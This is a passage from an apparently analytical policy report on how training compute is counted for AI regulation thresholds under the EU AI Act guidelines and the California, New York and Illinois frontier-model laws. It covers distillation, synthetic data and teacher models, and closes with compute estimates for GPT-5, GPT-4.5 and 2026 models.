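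Neither passage mentions teacher models. In February 2025, Pistillo and Villalobos pointed out that the Act left it unclear whether distillation counts when the teacher is below the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published that July, answer most of the question in an annex. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

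### One definition for each threshold

The European Commission defines training compute differently for its two thresholds. For the lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, which indicates whether a model is general-purpose, developers count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, which identifies models with systemic risk, they count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, apart from some listed exceptions.

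The 8-billion-parameter student whose training data included a trillion tokens of its teacher's text took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so it passes the test for a general-purpose model. For the 10^25 test, its developer adds the compute used to generate that text. This brings the total to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP if the developer kept all the generated text, or 8.8 × 10^24 if it kept one token in ten. Both totals are below 10^25 because the Commission lets developers leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

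Under the narrower definition, synthetic data can't make a small model general-purpose. Llama 3.2 1B took about 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP by the simple formula, and a model like it would stay below 10^23 however much text a large teacher had written for it. The 10^25 test applies only to general-purpose models, so such a model could in principle avoid both tests. The Commission can still treat it as general-purpose if it is good at a wide range of tasks.

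### What counts toward 10^25

The compute used to generate synthetic data counts if the data isn't public, and this includes the compute for samples the developer discarded. The European Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the best 10.

This rule probably covers reinforcement learning too. A model's attempts at a problem are unpublished synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them should count, including for attempts the developer discards.

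It also makes no exception for text bought through an API, although the buyer may not know the teacher's size. In the earlier example, where the teacher has between 50 and 500 billion active parameters, the student's total could be from 8.2 × 10^23 to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission asks for estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent in the developer's best judgement, and no single figure is within 30 per cent of both ends of that range. This hardly matters here, because both ends are far below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

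If a developer merges models, averages their parameters or starts training from existing ones, the total also includes the compute that trained those parameters. DeepSeek-R1's total therefore includes the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to pre-train V3's base model. For models trained separately and then joined, this rule gives the same total as the Frontier Model Forum's proposal.

A small model's total therefore depends on how it was made from a large one. Suppose a developer made an 8-billion-parameter model by removing most of Llama 3.1 405B's parameters and training the rest further. The model's total would start at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP because it kept some of the original parameters. The total for a model of the same size trained only on text generated by Llama 3.1 405B would not include that compute.

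### What stays out

The European Commission lists six kinds of compute that developers may leave out, and says the list may change as technology evolves:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- training the "parent model" used in distillation, which is the Commission's term for a teacher
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning
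- evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave
- research that improves the model only through lessons people learn from it, including failed attempts to generate data
- recomputation of activations to save memory.

The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. That is a good reason to exempt a developer that downloads a dataset, but it doesn't apply to the company that generated the data. The Commission makes no exception for that company, so a developer can remove generation compute from its total by publishing the data. It is unclear whether the developer would also have to publish the generated text it discarded.

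The Commission gives no reason for excluding the teacher's training. The exclusion fits awkwardly with its general rule, since a teacher's training contributes to what the student can do. It could also be challenged in court, because Recital 111 refers to activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities. A company that trained a teacher only to produce a student could not deny intending to enhance the student's capabilities, although a company that trained the teacher for its own customers could.

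The exclusion applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". This probably means only that when a model learns from its own earlier outputs, the developer doesn't have to count its earlier training twice. Read literally, the phrase would let the developer leave that training out entirely, but the rule on inherited parameters would still require counting it. The exclusion applies more clearly to R1-Zero, which generated some of R1's training text but passed on no parameters. DeepSeek could therefore leave R1-Zero's training out of R1's total and count only the compute used to generate the text.

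For reward models, too, the Commission exempts only the training. Running a reward model to score attempts contributes to the main model's capabilities and isn't purely diagnostic, so it should count under the general rule. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, where the reward model was as large as the main model and the developer trained on one attempt in four, scoring took a third of the compute.

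The exemption for research leaves most experiments out of the count. It covers compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", so a strict reader could say that it would no longer apply if an AI system ran the experiments, drew the conclusions and changed the training method itself. The Commission doesn't mention full versions of a model that a developer trains and rejects, but its reason for counting discarded samples would apply equally well to those versions.

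### Estimates close to the threshold

The 30 per cent margin applies to the developer's overall estimate. If the student's developer reported 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be anything from 6.2 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25. For any reported figure above about 7.7 × 10^24, the true total could be above the threshold. Developers can't use the margin to subtract 30 per cent from their best estimate, and the European Commission expects them to document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

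A developer also has to estimate its compute before pre-training begins. This could be difficult for the student's developer, which may not know how much of the teacher's text it will reject until it has generated some. If the estimate is above 10^25, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it made the estimate. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep monitoring its compute use for as long as the model exists.

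### Whether a teacher's probabilities count

The Commission's annex has no explicit rule for distillation in which the teacher supplies probabilities instead of text. This matters for the 8-billion-parameter student, whose total exceeds the threshold only if the teacher's forward passes count.

The better reading is that a teacher's forward passes count when they supply probabilities for training a student. The European Commission exempts only the compute used to train a parent model, and a teacher that supplies probabilities is no longer in training. The general rule covers all compute that contributes to the student's capabilities. It would also be strange to count the teacher's forward passes when it generates text but not when it assigns probabilities to possible words.

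The Commission names distillation in its list of exemptions but still limits the exemption to training. This makes it hard to sustain an argument that the Commission meant to exempt distillation as a whole. A developer making that argument could say that probabilities aren't synthetic data in the ordinary sense, and that the list only gives examples.

The teacher's forward passes might even count toward the 10^23 test. Training uses the probabilities they produce to calculate each update to the student's parameters, so the compute used for those passes arguably contributes directly to the updates.

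| How the 8-billion-parameter model learns from the 405-billion-parameter one | Total for the 10^25 test |
|---|---|
| A trillion tokens of unpublished text, all kept | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| The same amount of text, with one token in ten kept | 8.8 × 10^24 |
| A trillion tokens of text that the developer publishes | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Probabilities for all 15 trillion tokens, if forward passes count | 1.3 × 10^25 |
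| Probabilities for all 15 trillion tokens, if they don't | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Inherited parameters, then training on 15 trillion tokens | 3.9 × 10^25 |

If forward passes count, the Commission's rule matches one of the settings that Busbridge and colleagues studied, in which the total includes running the teacher but not training it. They consider this setting suitable when the teacher already exists. It is much less suitable when a company trains a teacher for just one student, because the total then omits compute that the company used to produce that student.

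The answer could also decide whether Llama 4 Maverick is above the threshold. It is above if the forward passes in which Behemoth supplied its probabilities count towards Maverick's training compute. Most of those passes also served Behemoth's own training, but the Commission has no rule against counting an operation for two models.

### How the rules changed during drafting

Casper and colleagues report that the Commission's draft guidelines supported counting teacher models used for distillation. They cite the European Commission's *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the announcement that opened a consultation on 22 April. But the draft, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), doesn't mention distillation or teachers.

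Casper and colleagues may have inferred their reading from the draft's general rule, which covered activities "directly feeding into the training of the model". But a teacher's own training feeds into the student's only indirectly, through the outputs the student is trained on. The draft also excluded activities carried out before the large pre-training run. Its examples were research, prototypes and small test runs, but a teacher trained earlier could fall under the same exclusion. The draft therefore only weakly supports counting a teacher's training, and the final guidelines rule it out.

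The table compares the draft with the final text.

| Item | Draft, April 2025 | Final guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign that a model is general-purpose | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
| Unpublished synthetic data | Count, using reasonable estimates if necessary | Count, including discarded samples |
| Public synthetic data | No exemption | Leave out |
| Training of teachers and reward models | No rule | Leave out |
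| Experiments | Leave out if they precede the large pre-training run | Leave out if they help only through lessons people learn |
| Accuracy | Approximations that change the total by less than 5 per cent are valid | Within 30 per cent overall |
| Estimate before training | Pre-training only | The whole cumulative total |

The Commission raised the lower threshold because several of the small models behind its first figure came from academic groups and non-profits, which it decided weren't typical of the developers the Act targets. The original threshold of 10^22 FLOP would have brought Llama 3.2 1B under the general-purpose rules.

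The draft exempted research experiments based on when they were run, so those run after pre-training were not clearly exempt. The final text removed this condition.

The final rule on combined models also no longer names mixture-of-experts models built from several smaller models, as the Commission's draft did. It refers instead to merging, averaging and "integrating pre-existing model weights", which should still cover them.

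### The objection to tracking synthetic data

The Commission requires developers to count the compute used to generate unpublished synthetic data, despite the objections in the industry statement in the German lobby register. Erben and colleagues had also advised against this in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The European Commission did limit the burden on developers. They can choose any estimation method, approximate where precise information isn't available, and leave out public datasets and data from failed experiments. In the draft, the Commission had acknowledged that a developer using another company's model or dataset may not know how much text others rejected while producing it. It proposed accepting reasonable estimates if the developer documented its method.

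This doesn't fully settle the main concern in the industry statement, which is how to count datasets that a developer uses only in part. The Commission's rule on discarded data seems to require counting the whole dataset. But the Commission's reason is that the discarded samples were necessary to create the selected ones, and that isn't true of text that was left over. A developer that used half of a dataset because it needed no more has a reasonable case for counting only half, but one that selected the best half should count all of it.

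### Whether a distilled model inherits its teacher's total

Some legal advice goes further than the Commission. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says companies must take the original model's compute into account for distilled or quantised versions of a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Quantisation stores a model's parameters with less precision to save memory.

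This is right for quantised models, because a quantised model has the original's parameters in compressed form, so the compute that trained those parameters also went into the quantised model. If the original developer compresses it, the result is also legally the same model. The European Commission treats anything a developer does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle, not as the creation of a new model (paragraph 23 of its guidelines).

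DLA Piper is wrong about how compute is counted for distillation, because paragraph 122 explicitly exempts the training of parent models. If a rival of Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter student on text from Llama 3.1 405B, the student's total compute would not include the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used to train the larger model.

The answer is less certain if Meta trained the student. Paragraph 23 lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and the Commission responds by interpreting "model" broadly. If the Commission regarded the student as a further development of the 405B model, the student would share that model's legal status and would not need a separate compute total. But the Commission also says that a model's lifecycle begins with a large pre-training run. A student trained from scratch on 15 trillion tokens has had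 its own such run, so it is more likely to be a separate model with a separate total. A compressed copy of the 405B model, repaired with a short distillation run, is less likely to be a separate model because it would keep some of the original parameters.

### Modifying another company's model

A company that fine-tunes another company's model takes on its own duties under the AI Act only if it becomes the "provider" of the modified model. The European Commission considers it the provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

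For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train the whole model on another 5 trillion tokens. The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently that large. It made the limit relative because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat small and large models differently.

In the draft, the European Commission fixed the limits at a third of the legal thresholds, or about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3 × 10^24 for one with systemic risk. The final rule uses a third of the original model's compute instead. A company fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter student would have reached the draft limit after about 60 billion tokens, but it can use about 5 trillion under the final rule. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, mistakenly says that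 the threshold stayed the same.

Fixed limits remain only for modifiers that don't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. For an original model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the limit is 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP if the modifier knows or can estimate that figure and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP otherwise, so a developer that keeps the figure secret can lower its customers' limit fiftyfold.

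The Commission also dropped a rule that applied to the combined total. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it with 2 × 10^24 more, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. Under the draft, the second company would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk if it knew or should have known the original's compute. Under the final guidelines, it probably would not, because the modification used less than a third of the original compute. The original developer's model never reached the threshold either. If the second company added 4 × 10^24 instead, it would become a provider, and its model would total 1.3 × 10^25 because the compute used to train the inherited parameters counts.

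A limit of a third is also a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model. Training R1 from V3's base took about 5 per cent as many chip-hours as training the base, even with R1-Zero included, and greatly improved the model's reasoning. The same work by another company would have fallen far below the limit. DLA Piper says it has seen fine-tuning quickly change what open models can do with far less than a third of the original compute.

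Such a company could still become a provider, because the European Commission's underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that relied on the FAQ might not check its model's new abilities.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also assess and reduce the risks of the modified model.

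### Challenges and enforcement

Crossing 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, which its developer can contest by showing that the model isn't among the most advanced. The European Commission doesn't tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of ability, so this argument should become easier for an older model as newer ones overtake it. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers its case, and safety measures don't count as evidence that a model poses no systemic risk.

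When a student model learns from a powerful teacher, its compute total may understate its capability. The main safeguard is the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold. That power works only if somebody notices how capable the student is, whereas developers must notify the Commission themselves when a model meets the threshold.

Developers of new models have had these duties since 2 August 2025, and developers of models that were on the EU market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, so there has been little time so far for decisions on the annex's unclear points, such as how to treat a teacher's probabilities. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can revise or withdraw the guidelines, and it can change the 10^25 threshold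 through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without a full legislative process.

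## United States laws: thresholds with short definitions

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Each law explains how to count training compute in one sentence, while the European Commission uses an annex. The three laws share one template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. All three count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, and none has a rule for synthetic data, teacher models or experiments. New York's legislature passed a rule for distilled models in 2025 but repealed it in 2026.

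### Measures that no longer apply

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, set reporting requirements for models above the same 10^26 threshold, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of the state's current law.

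In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), part of the US Department of Commerce, published an export rule that gave more detail on how to count compute. It restricted exports of the most advanced models' parameters. The rule covered closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, and its definition of operations included those used in pre-training, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*.

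The rule also limited further training. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a closed model built from an open one would have needed a licence if the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or more than 25 per cent of the total. Approved data centres abroad could have fine-tuned a controlled model with up to 25 per cent of its original training operations, according to the copy of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the limit would have been 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

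These limits did little to restrict distillation, because the rule placed no new restrictions on using a controlled model through an API. A foreign customer could still have bought text from the model and trained a student on it. The bureau later announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce the requirements that were due to start on 15 May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

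### One definition in three states

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its threshold covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The amendment to New York's RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI, uses the same wording (New York State Senate, 2026), as does Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly).

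| Item | Rule in all three definitions |
|---|---|
| Original training run | Count |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count |
| Other material modifications to an earlier model | Count |
| Generating synthetic data | No rule |
| Running or training a teacher model | No rule |
| Experiments and failed runs | No rule |
| Estimation method and margin of error | No rule |

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls this "cumulative compute". The EU AI Act also uses the word "cumulative", but its total is broader because it includes the compute used to generate unpublished synthetic data.

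The states count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't avoid the threshold by training with whole numbers. The definitions don't distinguish between number formats, which suggests that an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

For reinforcement learning, the states' wording is probably broad enough to include the compute used to generate a model's attempts, because a developer can't do reinforcement learning without them. Counting this compute could decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose pre-training took 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the updates in reinforcement learning took 10^25. If the developer trained on one attempt in four, generating all the attempts took another 1.3 × 10^25, which raises the total from 9 × 10^25 to just over 10^26.

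A small trial that helps a developer choose a training method fits the definitions poorly, because it is neither the original run nor a modification of an earlier model. The same is true of a failed run, unless the developer continued from its saved parameters. But the definitions only list what the total "shall include", so the list may be incomplete, and a regulator could argue that other compute counts toward the total.

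The definitions also leave a gap for merged models. If a developer trains ten models with 2 × 10^25 FLOP each and averages their parameters, the merged model has ten original training runs. Counting all ten gives 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold, but the definitions refer to "the original training run" in the singular.

It is also unclear whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model counts as a frontier developer. If the original model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the fine-tuned version is above the threshold however little compute the company added. But New York's definition of a frontier developer refers to compute the person "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that the company must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 FLOP. Illinois's definition doesn't have those words, so a small company that fine-tuned a very large open model would have a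 weaker defence there.

### The distillation clause that New York repealed

The RAISE Act originally had two ways for a model to qualify as a frontier model. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that the legislature passed, a model qualified if:

- its training took more than 10^26 operations and its compute cost more than $100 million, or
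- its developer produced it by distilling a model that met those two conditions, and the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million.

The clause classified a student model by its origin and did not add the teacher's FLOP to the student's total. A regulator had to establish only whether the student had a qualifying teacher and whether the student's own training cost was high enough. It did not have to divide the teacher's compute among its students, because training more students would not have changed the first one's status.

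The Senate's definition of knowledge distillation covered any supervised learning technique that used a larger model "or the output of a larger artificial intelligence model" to train a smaller one. The smaller model could therefore qualify whether it learned from the larger model's text or its probabilities. A developer that used the larger model only to grade attempts in reinforcement learning could have argued that the definition didn't apply, because this wasn't supervised learning.

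The student also needed "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher, but the bill included no method for comparing them. It was therefore unclear whether a student would have qualified if it matched its teacher in programming but answered far fewer factual questions correctly.

The clause also covered only one generation of distillation. The teacher had to qualify through its own compute and cost, so a model distilled from a distilled model was not covered, even if the first student could do nearly everything the original teacher could.

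At 40 per cent utilisation and $2 per H100 hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the compute needed to train the 8-billion-parameter student from the earlier sections. Microsoft's phi-4 would also have fallen outside the clause. Its training took about 970,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.9 million at that price, and Epoch AI estimates that its teacher, GPT-4o, was trained with at most 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

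A student model could meet every condition without creating duties for its developer. The bill's main requirements applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models. A company that trained one $9 million student on a rival's outputs would have had a frontier model but no duties under those requirements, and would have needed to train twelve such students to pass $100 million. The clause therefore mainly affected companies that had already trained very large models, by extending their duties to the smaller models they distilled, and did little about rivals that might copy them.

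The clause was still in the act when the governor signed it in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes it as applying to a developer that spent at least $5 million to distil a model. This is slightly wrong, because the $5 million referred only to the cost of compute for the student's final training run. An article in the National Law Review also treats the clause as part of the law.

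Both descriptions are now out of date. The 2026 amendment repealed and replaced the entire article, and the new definitions don't mention distillation. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final version covers the same models as California's law.

### Two students of one large teacher

Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 1 trillion active parameters on about 33 trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer then trains two students from scratch, each with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. For the first student, the teacher generates 1 trillion of the tokens, and the developer keeps all of them. For the second, the teacher supplies probabilities for all 15 trillion tokens.

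| What the total includes | Student trained on text | Student trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Also the teacher's forward passes | 8.3 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Also the teacher's training | 2.1 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^26 |

The teacher is a frontier model in all three states. The students are frontier models only if their compute totals include the teacher's training. Including it is hard to reconcile with the definitions, because the teacher's training run isn't the student's original run, and a student trained from scratch has none of the teacher's parameters, so it isn't a modified version of the teacher.

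If the developer had instead made a student by removing most of the teacher's parameters and training the rest further, the student would be a modification of an earlier foundation model. Its total would start at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so all three laws would cover it.

New York's repeal of the distillation clause gives developers another argument for not counting the teacher's training compute, since the legislature considered a rule for distilled models and didn't keep it. But the legislature replaced the whole article with text close to California's, so it may not have made a separate decision about distillation.

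It is less clear whether the teacher's forward passes count. If the teacher runs alongside the second student and supplies probabilities for each update, its computation is arguably part of the student's original training run. The argument is weaker if the developer saved the probabilities beforehand, and weaker still for text the teacher generated before the student's training began. The definitions have no rule for any of these cases.

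Both students' totals stay below 10^26 FLOP even with the forward passes, so the answer doesn't matter for them. It would matter if the second student trained on more than about 41 trillion tokens. The first student would reach the threshold only if generation counted and the developer kept fewer than about one in 47 of the tokens the teacher generated.

Under the repealed New York clause, both students would have been frontier models if their capabilities were similar enough to the teacher's, because training each one would cost about $9 million at the same price and utilisation as before. If each student had 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, its own training would cost about $1 million. The student trained on text would then have fallen outside the clause. The one trained on probabilities might still have qualified, because running the teacher over its 15 trillion tokens would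 cost about $42 million, and that could count as part of the final training run if the teacher and student ran together.

Under the New York and Illinois laws, a large developer must assess the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models internally and regularly send the state a summary. This duty covers a teacher that the developer keeps for its own use, and training students with it arguably counts as internal use. But the developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for the student it releases to the public.

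### What cost and revenue tests add

The 2025 version of the RAISE Act used cost as a second test for large models. It defined compute cost as the cost of the final training run at average published US cloud prices when training began. A company with its own chips or a large discount therefore couldn't report a lower figure. But like a narrow FLOP count, the definition left out experiments and any synthetic data generated beforehand.

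At 40 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so the $100 million test would have excluded few models at first. If prices fell by a factor of 1.35 a year, the rate Erben and colleagues give, $100 million would pay for about 1.75 × 10^26 FLOP after three years. Because a model had to meet both conditions, the effective compute threshold would have risen without any change to the law. New York's cost test could only exclude models that met the compute test, unlike the separate thresholds that Casper and colleagues propose.

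HB 3506, an Illinois bill, sets its threshold by cost alone. It defines a developer as someone who has trained a foundation model using at least $100 million of computing at prevailing cloud prices. This avoids counting FLOP, but someone would still have to decide which computations to include in the cost.

The three enacted laws instead use company revenue, defining a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, this replaced New York's earlier test, which used compute spending.

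The revenue test affects only what developers must do, not which models the laws cover. In New York, for example, every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report serious safety incidents, but only large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Illinois also requires large developers to hire independent auditors from 2028.

Revenue is easier to verify than training compute, and a company can't lower it by moving work from training to data generation. But it is a poor measure of a model's risk. A startup could raise $1 billion, spend $280 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and avoid the heavier duties because it had no revenue yet. A company with billions in revenue has no duties under these laws if its largest model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, even when that model learned from a rival's much larger one.

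### Who could clarify the count

New York has the clearest route to a more detailed rule. Its law gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to Pozza, Scott and White. The office might be able to specify how developers should treat synthetic data or a teacher model's forward passes, as long as its rules fit the act's definition. It could not replace the 10^26 threshold, which is set in the act. From 2028, the office must report to the governor and legislature each year and can recommend changes to the law.

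Illinois's emergency management agency can recommend changes through annual reports that begin by January 2029, but the act gives it no express power to define training compute. The agency decides what information large developers must include in their annual disclosure statements, so it could perhaps ask them to itemise their compute. A company that believed all its models were below the threshold wouldn't have to file a statement.

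California's legislature accepted in the act's opening findings (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require additional legislation. A capable student model with a low compute total could fit that description.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a Trump administration executive order that sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models. The scheme has no compute threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers. The director could in principle include a distilled model because of its capabilities or its teacher model, but developers would not have to take part.

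The gaps in the state definitions will matter more as more models approach the threshold. Only a handful exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Outsiders may not be able to tell how developers have interpreted the definitions, because the transparency reports required by New York and Illinois must include a model's release date, languages and intended uses but don't have to include its training compute. A developer that decides its model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP doesn't have to publish that figure or explain what it left out.

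## GPT-5 and estimates of algorithmic progress: how the counting rule changes forecasts

Forecasts of how capable future models will be, and of how soon other developers will match today's best, depend on how fast the compute used to train the largest models grows and how fast the compute needed for a given level of ability falls. Both rates depend on what counts as training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, under a narrow count, but may have taken more under a wider one.

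### Why GPT-5's final run was probably smaller

OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of GPT-5 or GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-4.5 very likely used more, mainly because OpenAI had since found a better use for its chips.

The methods behind reasoning models had made extra post-training far more useful. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that takes $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. The new methods could match its performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, cutting the cost of the final run from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI calls this a rough estimate because the data are limited and the saving varies between benchmarks.

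OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or post-trained a smaller model until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, training data and compute for experiments on that scale, while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You says he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's weakness at programming as a disaster.

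This explains why OpenAI would have chosen a smaller run, but the figures behind the comparison are weak. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which it inferred from test scores. When Epoch estimated OpenAI's spending, it assumed chips and a training time that imply between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. On models with known compute, estimates from test scores were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. GPT-4.5 seems to have performed poorly for its compute, so the estimate from its test scores is likely to be too low.

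### Whether a wider count reverses the order

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic text probably wouldn't be enough to put GPT-5's total above GPT-4.5's. If GPT-4.5's final run took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and GPT-5's took 5 × 10^25, the gap is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A teacher model with 1 trillion active parameters would have to generate 75 trillion tokens to close it, nearly five times as many as Llama 3.1 405B trained on. At 3 per cent utilisation, which is typical of the synthetic datasets with published chip-hours, that would take 100,000 H100s about a year and a half. Less text would be enough if the two runs were closer in size.

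Counting a teacher model's training compute could reverse the order of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If GPT-4.5 taught GPT-5 and GPT-5's total included all of GPT-4.5's training compute, GPT-5's total would have to be higher than GPT-4.5's. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4.5 taught GPT-5.

Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, because OpenAI's research and development spending on compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. But that money paid for work on many models. GPT-4.5 accounted for roughly $390 million of the $500 million that Epoch AI attributes to final runs in the 2024 budget. If the whole 2024 budget were divided in the same proportion, GPT-4.5's share would be about $3.9 billion. GPT-5 would exceed that only if it accounted for more than 43 per cent of the 2025 budget.

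| What the total includes | Which model probably has the higher total |
|---|---|
| Final run only | GPT-4.5 |
| Final run and synthetic text | GPT-4.5, unless the final runs were close |
| Teacher's training as well | GPT-5 if GPT-4.5 was its teacher, otherwise unclear |
| Experiments as well | Possibly GPT-5, depending on how they are divided |

A forecaster who wants to know whether OpenAI was using more compute should therefore look at the company's total, which was rising.

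### The compute behind 2026 models

Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. The public evidence on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, fits this prediction but doesn't confirm it. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that training used 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days, but it gives no FLOP total and no source for the duration.

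That is 216 to 288 million chip-hours, within the 86 to 396 million that Epoch AI's assumptions imply for GPT-4.5. Whether Astra took more compute therefore depends on its chips. Chips as fast as an H100, running in 16-bit format at 40 per cent utilisation, would give a total of 3 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's GB200 generation is about two and a half times as fast, which would give 8 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, and training in 8-bit format could double that. Reinforcement learning would lower the average utilisation.

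An informal estimate on the LessWrong page *My picture of the present in AI* puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos at about 10^27 FLOP. It assumes 300 megawatts of chips running in 8-bit format for three months at 40 per cent utilisation. The figure is what Anthropic could have used, since the company hasn't disclosed what it did use.

In a July 2026 copy of its key findings, Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also says that training compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. The guesses for Astra and Mythos are mostly lower, but they are too uncertain to show that growth has slowed. Epoch AI has also begun estimating how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and serving users. Those estimates can show how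 much capacity a company has available, but not how much went into one model.

### Two estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the improvement in training methods that lets developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. Forecasters usually express it as a yearly factor. If reaching that level takes 10^25 FLOP this year and 2.5 × 10^24 next year, progress is fourfold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the standard earlier study, estimated progress in pre-training at about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023.

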